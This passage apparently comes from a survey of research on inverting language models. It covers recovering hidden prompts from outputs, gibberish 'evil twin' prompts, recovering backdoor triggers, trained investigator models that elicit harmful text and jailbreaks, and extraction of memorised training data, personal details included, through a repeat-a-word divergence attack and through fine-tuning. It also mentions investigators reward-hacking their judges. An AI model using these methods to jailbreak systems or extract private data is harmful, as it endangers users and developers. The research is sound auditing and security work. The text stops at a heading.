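SODA uses different distances for logits and text. With logits, it compares the probabilities produced by the candidate with those produced by the original prompt. With text, it measures how far the probability of each token in the target output falls below that of the model's top choice. This distance is zero whenever the model would choose the same text, so it relies on the model always picking the most likely token, which most deployed chatbots don't do.

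The next table shows exact recovery of random prompts of one to three tokens from TinyStories-33M, with a limit of 1,000 steps. The attacker sees the output text in every row, and also sees the logits of the most likely tokens in every row except the first.

| Visible logits per output token | 1 output token | 10 output tokens | 100 output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7% | 9.1% | 16.7% |
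| Top 1 | 1.6% | 26.1% | 69.0% |
| Top 10 | 34.7% | 86.2% | 89.3% |
| Top 100 | 91.8% | 97.2% | 93.3% |
| All 50,257 | 99.9% | 98.0% | 94.1% |

Revealing one number for each of 100 output tokens raises recovery from 16.7% to 69.0%. The top 100 logits, or 0.2% of the vocabulary, are almost as useful as the full list. Morris and colleagues' inverse model needed nearly the whole list, but SODA has the advantage of access to the model's weights, and the prompts here are very short.

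A short output reveals little about its prompt because many prompts produce the same output. There are about 127 trillion three-token prompts but only 50,257 possible first tokens of a reply, so each token is, on average, the model's top choice for about 2.5 billion prompts. When SODA was given one token of output, 98.2% of the prompts that passed its stopping test were not the original. The proportion fell to 48.8% with ten tokens and 15.0% with 25. With 50 tokens there were no false matches, but SODA still recovered only 16.5% of prompts because the search usually found no match.

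A false match is much less likely when a logit is visible, because a different prompt would have to reproduce an exact number as well as the same token. When the top logit was visible for two or more output tokens, none of the matches were false. This fits Nikolaou and colleagues' proof that different prompts almost always lead to different hidden states. Those differences show up in the logits even when the output text is identical.

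### Evil twins

Many substitutes look like nonsense. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, set out to find prompts that people can't read but that make a model behave as it would after an ordinary prompt. They measured the similarity of two prompts using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the outputs they produce:

KL = average of [log p(d|x) − log p(d|x′)]

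Here x is the original prompt, x′ is the candidate, and the average is over outputs d that the model generates from x. The divergence is zero only if each output has the same probability under both prompts. The candidate doesn't affect the first term, so minimising the divergence means finding the x′ that makes the sampled outputs most likely. This search requires the outputs but not the original prompt.

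The team used the open model Vicuna-7B to sample 100 outputs for each of 100 instructions, one of which was "Describe the star formation process." GPT-4, asked to guess that prompt from the outputs, suggested "What leads to the creation of new stars?", which had a divergence of 16.3. GCG found a garbled string ending in "cation of stars efect", with a divergence of 4.4. This means a typical output was about 80 times less likely after the garbled string than after the original instruction, and 12 million times less likely after GPT-4's question.

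Melamed and colleagues called such strings evil twins. The best ones came from starting GCG from GPT-4's readable guess, and they beat that guess on 92% of prompts. When GCG started from arbitrary tokens, its strings beat the guess on only 54%. The team also penalised strings to which the model assigned low probability, which produced more natural prompts but a worse match to the original on about 70% of instructions.

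Later work found patterns in these strings. Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, examined 208 ten-token strings that made the open model Pythia-6.9B produce a chosen sentence. They excluded continuations that the model had probably memorised, since short strings can also trigger memorised text. About 20% of the tokens had no effect. The last token was almost always essential, and it usually led naturally into the first word of the output. Other important tokens were loosely related to the subject, and a related word could sometimes replace them, such as "Iran" for "Tehran". The remaining tokens were filler, in that deleting one changed the output but many unrelated tokens could take its place.

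The strings remain unlike anything people write. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (Melamed, McCabe and Huang, 2025) found that they rely on tokens rare in the training data. A simple classifier could also distinguish the strings from natural prompts using only a few of the model's activations, even though both kinds of prompt led to similar outputs.

### Putting the prior back

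*BayesPrompt* (Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues, 2026) attributes these strings to the search ignoring the prior, p(x). A method such as GCG maximises only p(y|x), so in the three-prompt example from the first section it would choose C, which hardly anybody types. The paper uses the term "pseudoprompt" for a prompt that makes the answer at least as likely as the real question does but has almost no chance of occurring as ordinary text.

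BayesPrompt samples from p(x|y), which is proportional to p(y|x) p(x), using the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. An inverse model writes a first draft of the question backwards from the answer. The algorithm then repeatedly proposes replacing, inserting or deleting a token, and accepts the change with probability

min(1, [p(y|x′) p(x′) Q(x|x′)] / [p(y|x) p(x) Q(x′|x)])

Here x is the current prompt, x′ is the edited one, and Q(x′|x) is the probability of proposing that edit. If an edit and its reversal are equally likely to be proposed, the Q terms cancel. An edit that doubles the probability of the answer but makes the prompt 100 times less plausible then has a 2% chance of acceptance. GCG would accept this edit because it raises the probability of the answer. Because BayesPrompt samples prompts instead of looking for a single best one, repeated runs can also show the range of prompts that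 might have led to an answer.

Nando Tezoh and colleagues tested the method on 371 question-and-answer pairs with a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama. GCG's prompts made the answers more likely than the real questions did, but they were gibberish. BayesPrompt's prompts made the answers slightly less likely than the real questions did, but were by far the most natural. When a language model judged which prompt was most likely to elicit each answer, it chose BayesPrompt's 329 times, GCG's 13 times, those from a version of GCG that includes p(x) 6 times, and those from a method that searches over embeddings 23 times.

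That comparison favours BayesPrompt, because it started from a fluent draft while its rivals started from random tokens, and the judge was told to consider how natural each question was. GCG with p(x) still produced pseudoprompts from a random start. When it started from the same kind of draft as BayesPrompt, it came close to BayesPrompt on the probability of the answer and on fluency. Restoring the prior gives the search a better objective, but a search that changes one token at a time may never reach readable text from a random start.

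A readable prompt can also be wrong. One real question was who had the most Wimbledon singles titles, and the answer was Roger Federer. BayesPrompt returned "who won the world's best men's player award in 2018 tennis wikipedia page", which gets the same answer but is a different question. Another real question was when Texas joined the United States. BayesPrompt replaced it with a question about a book, which got the answer "around 1960". Many plausible questions can have the same name or date as their answer, and the prior isn't enough to identify which one a particular person typed.

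The prior adds much less when the attacker can see the logits. *GPT, But Backwards* added a small reward for fluency to SODA's search. Exact recovery rose from 95.7% to 98.1% on children's stories and from 87.6% to 88.7% on Reddit comments, but fell from 79.5% to 75.3% on random strings. Full logits already come close to identifying the prompt, and when the prompt isn't natural text, a preference for natural text can only steer the search away from it.

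A search can also return gibberish because it fails to find the best-fitting prompt. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) prove that, under mild conditions and with enough data, no other prompt can fit a model's outputs as well as the one that generated them. A perfect search would then return the original even without the prior p(x), so an evil twin found from many outputs fits them slightly less well than the original. But when there is only one answer to fit, a pseudoprompt can fit it better than the original, as GCG's results on the question-and-answer pairs show.

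Hu and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They gave it a system prompt saying it loved a particular animal, had it continue thousands of number sequences, and tried to recover the system prompt from the numbers. They scored each candidate prompt by its loss, the average negative log-probability of the data, so lower is better. The original prompt scored 0.410 and an empty prompt 0.523. GCG reached 0.470 with gibberish, and none of its 20 attempts named the animal. Penalising unnatural text made GCG's prompts more fluent but raised the loss to 0.517.

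Their own method, SALVE, first optimises a soft prompt, a set of vectors that need not correspond to any real tokens. It then prompts the model to put the soft prompt into words, building a description sentence by sentence and keeping the versions that fit the data best. SALVE's prompts scored 0.437, and 18 of 20 named the right animal. They were more readable than GCG's and fit the data better, so in this case GCG had returned gibberish because its search had failed. SALVE recovered the meaning of the system prompt but not its exact words.

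### Backdoors and private data

*GPT, But Backwards* also tried SODA on three security problems. The first was finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours trained into a model and triggered by a secret phrase. The organisers of a 2023 competition had planted backdoors in the test model, a version of Pythia with 1.4 billion parameters. SODA recovered six of the secret phrases, each in under 1,000 steps. These were the organisers' original phrases, not substitutes with the same effect, which matters to an auditor trying to find out how someone tampered with a model.

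The paper doesn't report how many backdoors SODA failed to find, so the six successes don't give a detection rate. The search also started from the logits of the backdoored output, so an auditor would need a record of the bad behaviour, or at least a good idea of what it looked like, before using SODA to find the cause.

The second test used 5,000 extracts of 15 to 24 tokens from synthetic chats containing invented names, passwords, addresses and similar details. Of about 20,300 tokens of personal data, SODA recovered 139 (0.7%) in their correct positions, including 9 from passwords and 15 from identity card numbers. That was more than twice as many as any other method recovered. SODA recovered 2.9% of the other tokens, probably because ordinary words are more predictable than names and numbers.

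The threat to any one user was small. SODA didn't recover any complete extracts, and one token is often only a fragment of a password or number. An attacker would also struggle to pick out the correct tokens, since the stopping test confirms only a complete prompt. An attacker with a very large collection of logits might still obtain some useful details.

The third use is checking a claim that a model produced some damaging text. If SODA finds a prompt that exactly reproduces the recorded logits, the claim is almost certainly true, because the tests with full logits produced no false matches. SODA finds about 90% of random four-token prompts within 1,000 steps, and the paper concludes that a failed search gives 90% confidence that no four-token prompt produced the output. But that confidence should also depend on the evidence available before the search. An investigator who was already 90%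 sure that such a prompt existed should still be about 47% sure after a failed search.

### From small models to large ones

The SODA results give little reason to expect exact recovery to work on large models, though they don't show that such models are safe from it. The largest model tested had 3 billion parameters, and recovery from it was close to zero for eight-token inputs. Real prompts are often hundreds of tokens long once they include the operator's instructions. A full search on the 3-billion-parameter model took about 25 minutes, and an investigator who doesn't know the prompt's length must repeat it for each possible length.

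The paper argues that vocabulary size and prompt length matter more than the number of parameters. GPT-2 XL is nearly 18 times larger than GPT-2 Small but was about as easy to invert, and it was easier to invert than the smallest Qwen model. Qwen's vocabulary is about three times the size of GPT-2's, which makes the space of ten-token prompts about 64,000 times larger. However, the larger Qwen model was harder to invert than the smaller one with the same vocabulary, with success rates of 42.4% and 67.4% respectively at five tokens. Five models that also differ in training and design are too few to separate these effects.

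Larger models probably still hold the information needed to identify the input. von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, compared the final hidden states of many prompts in Llama 3 and Qwen models and found no two identical, either at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits produced a few identical pairs. The most similar prompts also became harder to tell apart as they grew longer. A search for a long prompt therefore has more candidates to consider and weaker evidence for choosing between them.

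The search is also harder for models that reason before answering if the service hides the reasoning. SODA calculates each output token's probability from the prompt and all the output before it, so the search would have to reconstruct the hidden reasoning as well as the prompt.

The evidence from small models is more useful to an auditor who will accept any prompt that produces the output. Jones and colleagues found that ARCA's prompts were more natural on GPT-J than on the smaller GPT-2, and SALVE worked on a model with 7 billion parameters. Prompts can also transfer from one model to another. When Jones and colleagues gave GPT-3 a sample of 100 prompts that had made GPT-2 produce toxic comments, 20 had a similar effect. The evil twins from Vicuna-7B transferred better. GPT-4 gave its top rating to its own replies to 62 of the 100 twins, and to Google's Gemini Pro's replies to 75. The search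 for the twins started from readable guesses written by GPT-4, but it used gradients only from Vicuna.

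## Models trained to write prompts that elicit unwanted behaviour

A search method such as GCG or SODA starts from scratch for every target output, so an auditor with thousands of unwanted outputs to test must run thousands of searches. An auditor can instead train a second model once to write a prompt for any output it receives. Each new prompt then takes no longer than generating a few sentences. Researchers call this amortisation, because the computation used in one training run is spread over every later use. The inverse models that recover hidden prompts are amortised too, but an auditor doesn't need the original prompt and usually wants several different prompts that produce the output.

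### Reverse language models

A reverse language model writes text backwards, as Suhail and colleagues' inverse model does. Pfau, Infanger and colleagues (2023) trained a small one, with 160 million parameters, in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors Using Reverse Language Models*. Given a toxic statement, the model writes text likely to come before that statement. This estimates p(x|y) for text in general, but the target model, Pythia-160M, may respond differently, so the team used the reverse model to guide a search for prompts that gave toxic statements a high probability in the target.

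These prompts made toxic continuations more probable than GCG's did, and they were also more likely to work on Llama 2. This is probably because GCG's strings exploit details of a single model, while a reverse model learns patterns of ordinary text that other models have also learned.

*LEDOM* (2025) describes a later reverse model that can work back from a number to equations that lead to it. The model also wrote harmful text when given a prompt that would trigger an ordinary model's safeguards, because safety training for forward generation doesn't carry over to writing in reverse. Such a model needs its own safeguards if it is released for auditing.

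### Training an investigator

Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, trained models they call investigators to write prompts for one target model, Meta's Llama-3.1 8B. They first ran the target on ordinary prompts and recorded its replies, since finding the reply to a known prompt is far easier than finding a prompt for a known reply. They then fine-tuned another copy of Llama to predict each prompt from its reply. One experiment used a million passages from the web, and another used 110,163 messages that people had sent to ChatGPT. After this stage, the investigator's prompts were on the right subject but often failed to produce the desired output.

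The next step was preference training. The investigator writes several prompts for an output y, and the target's p(y|x) determines which of any two is better. A method called direct preference optimisation (DPO) then adjusts the investigator to increase

log σ(β [log(pθ(x⁺|y) / p_ref(x⁺|y)) − log(pθ(x⁻|y) / p_ref(x⁻|y))])

Here x⁺ is the better prompt and x⁻ the worse one, pθ is the investigator, and p_ref is a copy of the investigator from before the update. The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the investigator stays to the copy. The expression grows as the investigator favours x⁺ over x⁻ more strongly than the copy does. This step needs the target's probabilities but not its gradients. The outputs don't have to come from the target, so an auditor can supply text that the target would not normally write.

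Preference training tends to settle on a single trick. To find others, the team ran further rounds that scored each prompt by

log p(y|x) − λ log p_prev(x|y)

where p_prev is the average of the investigators from earlier rounds. With λ at 0.5, a prompt that those investigators were 100 times less likely to write can be 10 times less effective and still get the same score. The final investigator is a mixture of the models from all the rounds. Li and colleagues show that this procedure is a version of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, an established optimisation method, applied to the objective

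average of [log p(y|x) − β₁ log pθ(x|y) + β₂ log p(x)]

The average is over prompts that the investigator writes. The first term rewards prompts that produce the output. The second rewards diversity, because it is large when no single prompt is very likely, and the third rewards fluency. If β₁ and β₂ are both 1, the objective equals log p(y) minus the KL divergence between the investigator's distribution over prompts and the posterior, p(x|y). The investigator can't change log p(y), so the best investigator samples from the posterior. It would do this in one step, whereas Nando Tezoh and colleagues use a long series of edits for each answer.

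In practice, Li and colleagues chose other weights. In their first experiment, β₁ was 0.6 and β₂ was 0.1. With these weights, an ideal investigator given the three-prompt example from the first section would write prompt C 83% of the time, A 13% and B 4%. But prompt A has the highest posterior probability, so these weights suit an auditor better than someone trying to recover a user's prompt.

*Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) had already tried to combine success with variety by training a model to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward. Success was hard to balance against natural wording. When natural wording had too much weight, the model stopped writing prompts that worked, so the team trained a new model on the successful prompts the first one had collected.

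### Repetition and continuation

One harmless phrase that Li and colleagues tried to elicit was "most inexhaustible source of magic". After preference training, the investigator's prompt was an instruction to repeat the phrase, followed by the phrase itself. After a later round of training that penalised such prompts, the investigator introduced a famous quotation from J.K. Rowling and gave its opening words, "Words are our", for the target model to finish.

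Both prompts are meant to elicit the same output, but the first shows an auditor only that the target can copy, which would be true for almost any phrase. The second tests what the target has learned to predict after the opening words, although a correct ending doesn't by itself prove that the target stored the line.

The penalty also made the investigator more effective overall. On 4,096 web passages, preference training improved the average log-probability score from −1.23 to −0.92, but entropy, which measures variety, fell from 0.90 to 0.40. Mixing four rounds raised entropy to 1.43. The average score dropped back to −1.15, but the score of the best prompt for each passage improved from −0.62 to −0.53, so different approaches evidently worked best for different passages. For a passage about the red panda, the first round's prompt contained most of the passage, while a later one began with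 news of an invented genetic study.

### What the investigators elicited

Li and colleagues tested whether the investigator could elicit harmful text from the target. They used 574 harmful sentences for the target to reproduce exactly and 50 requests that it should refuse, all from AdvBench, a standard collection. The investigator wrote 25 prompts for each sentence or request, and the team used the best one. The table shows success rates for prompts developed against Llama-3.1 8B and then tried on other models. The last column gives results for an investigator whose initial training used artificial conversations instead of real ones.

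| Model tested | Exact sentences | Requests | Requests, artificial training conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 98.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 75.8% | 98% | 88% |
| GPT-4o, prompt in system message | 10.6% | 28% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, prompt in user message | 9.4% | 16% | 8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.9% | 26% | 0% |

Preference training accounts for most of the success on Llama-3.1 8B. Without it, the investigator succeeded on only 42% of requests and 2.6% of exact sentences. The paper also compares its results with 56–57% for GCG, but those figures come from an earlier model, Llama 2, and different test data. A rival method, Adaptive Attacks, also reached 100% on requests, so the investigator's advantage there is its shorter prompts. Even a 1-billion-parameter investigator succeeded on 84% of requests to the 8-billion-parameter target.

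In the published examples of eliciting exact sentences, the prompts contained the sentence and told the model to repeat it, which is the repetition trick again. These results are less alarming than they look, because a model that repeats a threat on request breaks a rule but gives the user no new information.

Prompts transferred well to the larger Llama model, which comes from the same developer, and much less well to GPT-4o and Claude. Even that limited transfer seems to depend heavily on jailbreaks written by users, which the real conversations probably included. When the team replaced those conversations with artificial ones, success on Claude fell from 26% to zero. All four models date from 2024, so the rates are a poor guide to current models. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) found that a model of the joint distribution of prompts and responses can yield prompts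 that transfer to safety-trained systems, including commercial ones.

For hallucinations and odd behaviour, an auditor knows what kind of reply to look for but not its exact words. Li and colleagues describe the reply with a rubric, which pairs a question about it with the answer they hope to get. One model writes a reply that would satisfy the rubric, and an investigator model then writes a prompt to elicit it. Training a single model to write prompts directly from the rubric worked no better than skipping preference training.

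The 3,600 hallucination rubrics came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The mixture of investigators elicited the misconception from the instruction-trained Llama-3.1 8B in 85% of cases, compared with 82% before preference training. For aberrant behaviours, the team used 3,804 descriptions from the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, and the success rate rose from 76% to 81%.

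The later training therefore added only a few percentage points. These tests also counted a success if any of 25 prompts worked. If the attempts were independent and every rubric equally hard, a success rate of about 7% per prompt would be enough to reach 85% overall.

### A flaw in the target or a lenient judge

Two of the published hallucinations show how much the judge affects what counts as one. In the first, the prompt asked what cues matadors use to provoke a bull, and Llama's output included the cape's colour among the things that make it charge. This is a real flaw, because the question was reasonable and the answer presented a common misconception as fact. In the second, the prompt was a first-person account of being bitten by a vampire, and Llama continued the story. Under the rubric, this counted as a claim that vampire bites turn people into vampires, though most readers would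 call it fiction.

The examples of aberrant behaviour have the same weakness. Several prompts asked the target to rewrite a passage from the perspective of somebody who can't throw things away. A model that does this well is following instructions, so the 81% is not evidence that Llama has disordered tendencies of its own.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their GPT-4 judge for harmful requests produces some false positives. They also saw reward hacking, in which an investigator model learns to satisfy the judge without eliciting the intended behaviour. To reduce this, they had a second model score the harmfulness of replies during training, but that model can also make mistakes.

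*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) measured such mistakes against human labels. A classifier built for the task caught 97.4% of harmful replies, and 83.5% of the replies it flagged were harmful. Three general chat models used as judges wrongly flagged about as many replies or fewer, but caught only 6% to 65% of harmful ones. If 30 of 100 replies were harmful, the classifier would report 35 successes at these rates, the best chat model between 20 and 25, and the worst about 2.

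Judges may do even worse on difficult cases. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human labels for replies to five kinds of attack and found that four widely used judges were, on average, only slightly better than chance. People labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful, so this result applies to doubtful cases, not to the many obvious refusals. The labels also measured willingness to comply, so instructions that would fail in practice still counted as harmful, and even the human-checked rates may overstate the danger.

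Repeated attempts make false positives more damaging. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of acceptable replies, 25 independent attempts will produce at least one false success 22% of the time. One attack in that study made up to 10,000 attempts per request, and its success rate was among the most inflated. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) liken comparing a one-attempt rate with a best-of-many rate to judging a new drug by two-year survival and the old one by three-year survival.

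*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends multiplying a reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are actually harmful. In the example of 100 replies, this lowers the classifier's count of harmful replies from 35 to 29, close to the true 30. This correction does not help when the judge misses most harmful replies, so an auditor also needs people to check a sample of the replies that the judge did not flag.

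Researchers can also test an auditor on models whose faults they already know. *AuditBench* (2026) uses models in which researchers have planted hidden behaviours. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questions each model 16 times with each set of tools, and the researchers can compare its conclusions with the behaviour they planted.

### Auditing newer models

Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, object that even a confirmed flaw found by Li and colleagues' method may be one that no ordinary user would encounter, because the method's success can depend on the exact wording of a prompt. They instead search for categories of ordinary messages. In one version, they train a model to write descriptions of categories, and a separate model, which they leave unchanged, turns each description into realistic messages. The training rewards categories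 in which replies often break a chosen principle. Because only the first model learns from the reward, the messages stay natural and varied.

The search covered 12 principles and seven models, including Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4.1-Mini. It beat random sampling of categories throughout. Requests for funny names for women's courses led Claude Sonnet 4 to offer sexist stereotypes. Requests in Chinese for a timeline of the distant future in list form led Llama-3.1 8B to predict that AI would rule humanity. Rahn and colleagues point out that none of these messages is a jailbreak.

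Categories also help an auditor judge how much a flaw matters. If one message in 1,000 falls into a category and 5% of the replies break the principle, a service that answers 100 million messages a day will produce 5,000 such replies daily. An auditor cannot make a similar estimate for one finely tuned prompt without knowing how often people write something close to it.

In *WeirdChat*, Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) audited more recent open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemma 4 31B and two versions of Qwen3.6. Several of the researchers had worked on the 2025 investigators, but this time they evolved prompts towards a behaviour or generated and tested prompts in large numbers. They found more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour. DeepSeek's model replied in Russian to an English question about a lifeboat dilemma. Other models gave some dangerous replies, such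 as encouraging self-harm when the user's message had not asked for it.

Their first judge for self-harm counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful, and the search exploited such errors. People therefore reviewed the replies from each search, and the team revised the judge's rubric until its verdicts consistently matched the reviewers'. The team then sampled many replies to each type of prompt. Some behaviours appeared in about 1% of replies and others in nearly all of them. These rates are much stronger evidence than a single success, but they don't measure how often people send such prompts.

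Other auditors do not train an investigator. *BLOOM-WILT* has an auditing model revise its approach after each conversation and favours replies from the target that are relevant to the behaviour. It beat a simpler auditor in 30 of 32 combinations of model and behaviour, and changed which models appeared safest. A model's low failure rate can therefore be due to a weak auditor.

To measure how likely a failure is, an auditor has to specify which prompts count and how likely each one is. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) do this in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* by using random numbers to select tokens from another model's vocabulary. They keep the prompts that produce the worst replies, generate similar ones, and repeat, recording what share they keep each time. If they keep a tenth twice, and 30% of the final prompts pass the threshold for failure, the probability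 of failure is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%.

The method needs only text replies, and as few as 200 can be enough. Eshra and colleagues used it to measure how often 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave excessively long replies, and how often the ten open-weight models among them produced repetitive text. The estimates varied widely depending on which model supplied the vocabulary. They allow a fair comparison between models given the same prompts, but random tokens don't resemble what customers type, and the researchers warn against treating the results as failure rates in real use.

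## Extracting memorised training text with adversarial prompts

In one prompt, Li and colleagues' investigator gave Llama the opening words of a J.K. Rowling quotation to complete. Attackers use the same idea to recover text from a model's training data. Some supply the start of a particular passage and check whether the model continues it correctly. Others don't know what the training data contains, so they look for prompts that make the model produce any memorised text.

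### Why models continue some passages word for word

Developers train a model by repeatedly adjusting its weights to raise the probability of each next token in the training text. The model learns only general patterns from most passages. But when the same passage appears many times, or when developers train on the whole dataset several times, the adjustments can accumulate until the model assigns every token in the passage a probability close to 1.

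To reproduce a long memorised passage, a model has to be nearly certain of each token, because the token probabilities multiply. A model that gives each of the next 50 tokens a probability of 0.99 will reproduce all 50 about 61% of the time. At 0.9 per token the rate falls to 0.5%, and at 0.5 to about one in 10^15.

In the standard test for memorisation, researchers give a model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its known training text and check whether it produces the other 50 exactly (*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, 2026). Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, put the usual result at roughly 1% of the training data. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) gives a range of 0.1% to 10%, because the estimates depend on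 the model, the dataset and the method. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* that a model can encode a passage that no prompt will reliably bring out, so these are minimum figures.

The standard test requires a copy of the training text, which an outside attacker rarely has. Nasr and colleagues tried a method that doesn't need one. They prompted a range of open-weight models with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia and had each model generate a billion tokens. Between 0.03% and 1.4% of each model's tokens belonged to 50-token sequences copied from known datasets, and each model produced between about 39,000 and 2.9 million different copied sequences. Larger models and models trained for longer generally leaked more.

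In an earlier attack on GPT-2, in 2021, researchers used much the same kind of prompt but confirmed only about 600 memorised examples. They had to look up outputs by hand on Google. The prompts had probably extracted far more memorised text than anyone realised, but the checking was too slow to reveal it.

Random prompts still miss much of what a model has memorised. For GPT-Neo 6B, Nasr and colleagues had a list of 5,010 passages that the model could complete when given the true opening, which is the standard test for memorisation. After several hundred billion tokens of output, random prompts had recovered 1,799 of them, or 36%. Random prompts also recovered 618 passages that the standard test had missed, so neither method finds everything.

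### What chat training hides

Nasr and colleagues then tried the random snippets on GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Only 0.02% of the 50 million tokens it generated belonged to copied sequences, a smaller share than for any open model they tested. For GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a related model that OpenAI had not trained for conversation, the figure was 0.85%, about 40 times as high.

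Part of the difference comes from the chat format. A chat program puts the user's message into a template that ends with a marker opening the model's turn, so the model starts a reply instead of continuing the user's sentence. Safety training can also contribute, and OpenAI's description of GPT-4 mentions refusing requests related to extracting training data.

Neither change removes the memorised text from the weights. Initial training usually lasts far longer than fine-tuning, and Nasr and colleagues think this is why the model forgets so little. They tested the idea on the 1,000 longest passages they had recovered from ChatGPT by another method, described below. They gave each model a passage without its last 50 tokens and asked for the rest. The chat model completed 3.5% of the passages exactly and came close on a further 4%, while the Instruct model completed 75%.

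The chat model had already produced every one of those passages in response to a different prompt. Chat training had made p(y|x) low for memorised text y after ordinary prompts x, but left it much higher after some unusual ones. A developer who ran only the standard test on the finished chatbot would have missed more than 90% of these passages.

### The divergence attack

The unusual prompts were instructions for ChatGPT to repeat a single word indefinitely. GPT-3.5 Turbo would repeat the word several hundred times and then switch to unrelated text, a change that Nasr and colleagues called divergence. Much of that text was nonsense, but some was copied from the training data. These prompts made the model produce memorised text at 150 times its normal rate, or about 3% of its output.

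The team recovered more than 10,000 different memorised examples for $200 in fees. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the version published two years later, gives the exact number as 27,171. The longest example was a website's terms of service, at more than 4,000 characters. Others included paragraphs from novels, whole poems, computer code and the abstract of a scientific paper.

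The team searched 15,000 outputs for personal details such as names, addresses and phone numbers, then checked whether each one appeared in known web data. They found real personal information in 16.9% of the outputs. In the 2025 version, a narrower automated search for only phone numbers and email addresses found them in 9.5%. These details came from the public web, but the people concerned may not have expected a chatbot to repeat them to strangers.

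#### How the team checked the matches

OpenAI does not publish its training data, so Nasr and colleagues built a substitute by combining four large public training datasets into nine terabytes of text. They indexed it with a suffix array, a sorted list of every position in the text, which lets a program look up a sequence as a person looks up a word in a dictionary. They counted an output as memorised if at least 50 tokens in a row appeared word for word in the collection.

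The researchers chose the length by measuring how much separate texts overlap by chance. Apart from direct quotations, news articles written after the datasets were compiled shared no run longer than 25 tokens with them, and the researchers doubled this to 50 to be safe. A much shorter limit would have counted many phrases that a model can predict without having memorised them.

The method misses training text that isn't in the collection. The researchers searched Google by hand for 494 outputs and found 150 of them online, while the automated search had found only 70. ChatGPT's output therefore probably contained about twice as much memorised text as they reported.

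The total amount of text the model had memorised is much less certain. More than 93% of the recovered examples appeared only once, which suggests that many others had yet to appear at all. A statistical estimate gave a minimum of 1.5 million different 50-token sequences. Nasr and colleagues thought the total was more likely to be hundreds of millions, or about a gigabyte of text. This assumes that further queries to ChatGPT would have followed the same pattern as queries to GPT-Neo 6B.

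#### Why repetition worked

Nasr and colleagues offered several tentative explanations. One is that OpenAI may have trained the model on the same data many times. Developers who want a small model that is cheap to run often train it on more text than would otherwise be efficient, and they may have to reuse good text. In a separate test on other models, the team extracted more text from those trained on the same data more times. Repeated training could explain why ChatGPT had memorised so much text, but not why repeating a word made it output that text.

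The team measured how likely the Instruct model, whose probabilities are visible, was to keep repeating a word. After about 250 repeats of a single-token word, the probability of another repeat fell quickly from 90% to below 0.1%. For words of two or three tokens, it stayed above 99% even after several thousand repeats. The researchers could not explain the difference, but it matches what they saw in ChatGPT, which never diverged when repeating multi-token words.

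They also suspected that a long run of one token acts like the marker that separates documents in the training data. Developers join many documents into one long sequence, and the model learns to ignore the text before a marker when predicting what follows it. If repetition has a similar effect, the model may ignore the conversation and begin a new document. In LLaMA 7B, some of the internal values for a repeated token came to resemble those for the marker that begins a sequence. However, LLaMA 7B did not produce training text when it diverged. Such a reset could explain why a model stops doing its task, but something else must determine whether it then outputs memorised text.

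The results in the 2025 version support the same conclusion. All 12 open models in one test diverged, but they almost never produced memorised text when they did. LLaMA 65B produced it in fewer than 0.14% of cases. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro diverged in 44% of 3,750 attempts, and 0.35% of the tokens in those outputs were copied. The copied tokens came from only 23 documents, and the attack cost $113. The attack did not work on GPT-4.

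#### Undoing chat training

Because the divergence attack depended on a peculiarity of one model, Nasr and colleagues also used 1,000 examples to fine-tune chat models to continue text instead of holding a conversation. This requires access to a fine-tuning service or to the weights, so it is a stronger attack than a prompt alone. But it shows more clearly what chat training had concealed. The table gives the share of output tokens that belonged to copied 50-token sequences, excluding any that were in the fine-tuning examples.

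| Model | As released | Fine-tuned on ordinary documents | Fine-tuned on text already extracted from ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.08% | 4.3% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4 | 0.60% | 4.8% | 11.4% |
| Llama-2 Chat 70B | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.4% |

Fine-tuning cost about $3 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and $30 for GPT-4. GPT-4 had resisted the divergence attack, so its results are good evidence that a model can withstand one extraction method and still hold a great deal of memorised text. The same is true of Llama-2 Chat. Its base version, which had no chat training, produced copied text at a rate of 4.1%, and the better of the two fine-tuned versions reached only about a third of that rate.

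An attacker can also ask a fine-tuned model for a particular document. When given the beginning of a passage that ChatGPT was known to have memorised, the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly in more than 75% of cases. It did so for about 4% of extracts from published books, which may or may not have been in the training data. Other researchers have since pursued this approach. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), cited in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026), reports that fine-tuning activates word-for-word recall of copyrighted books.

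#### The response

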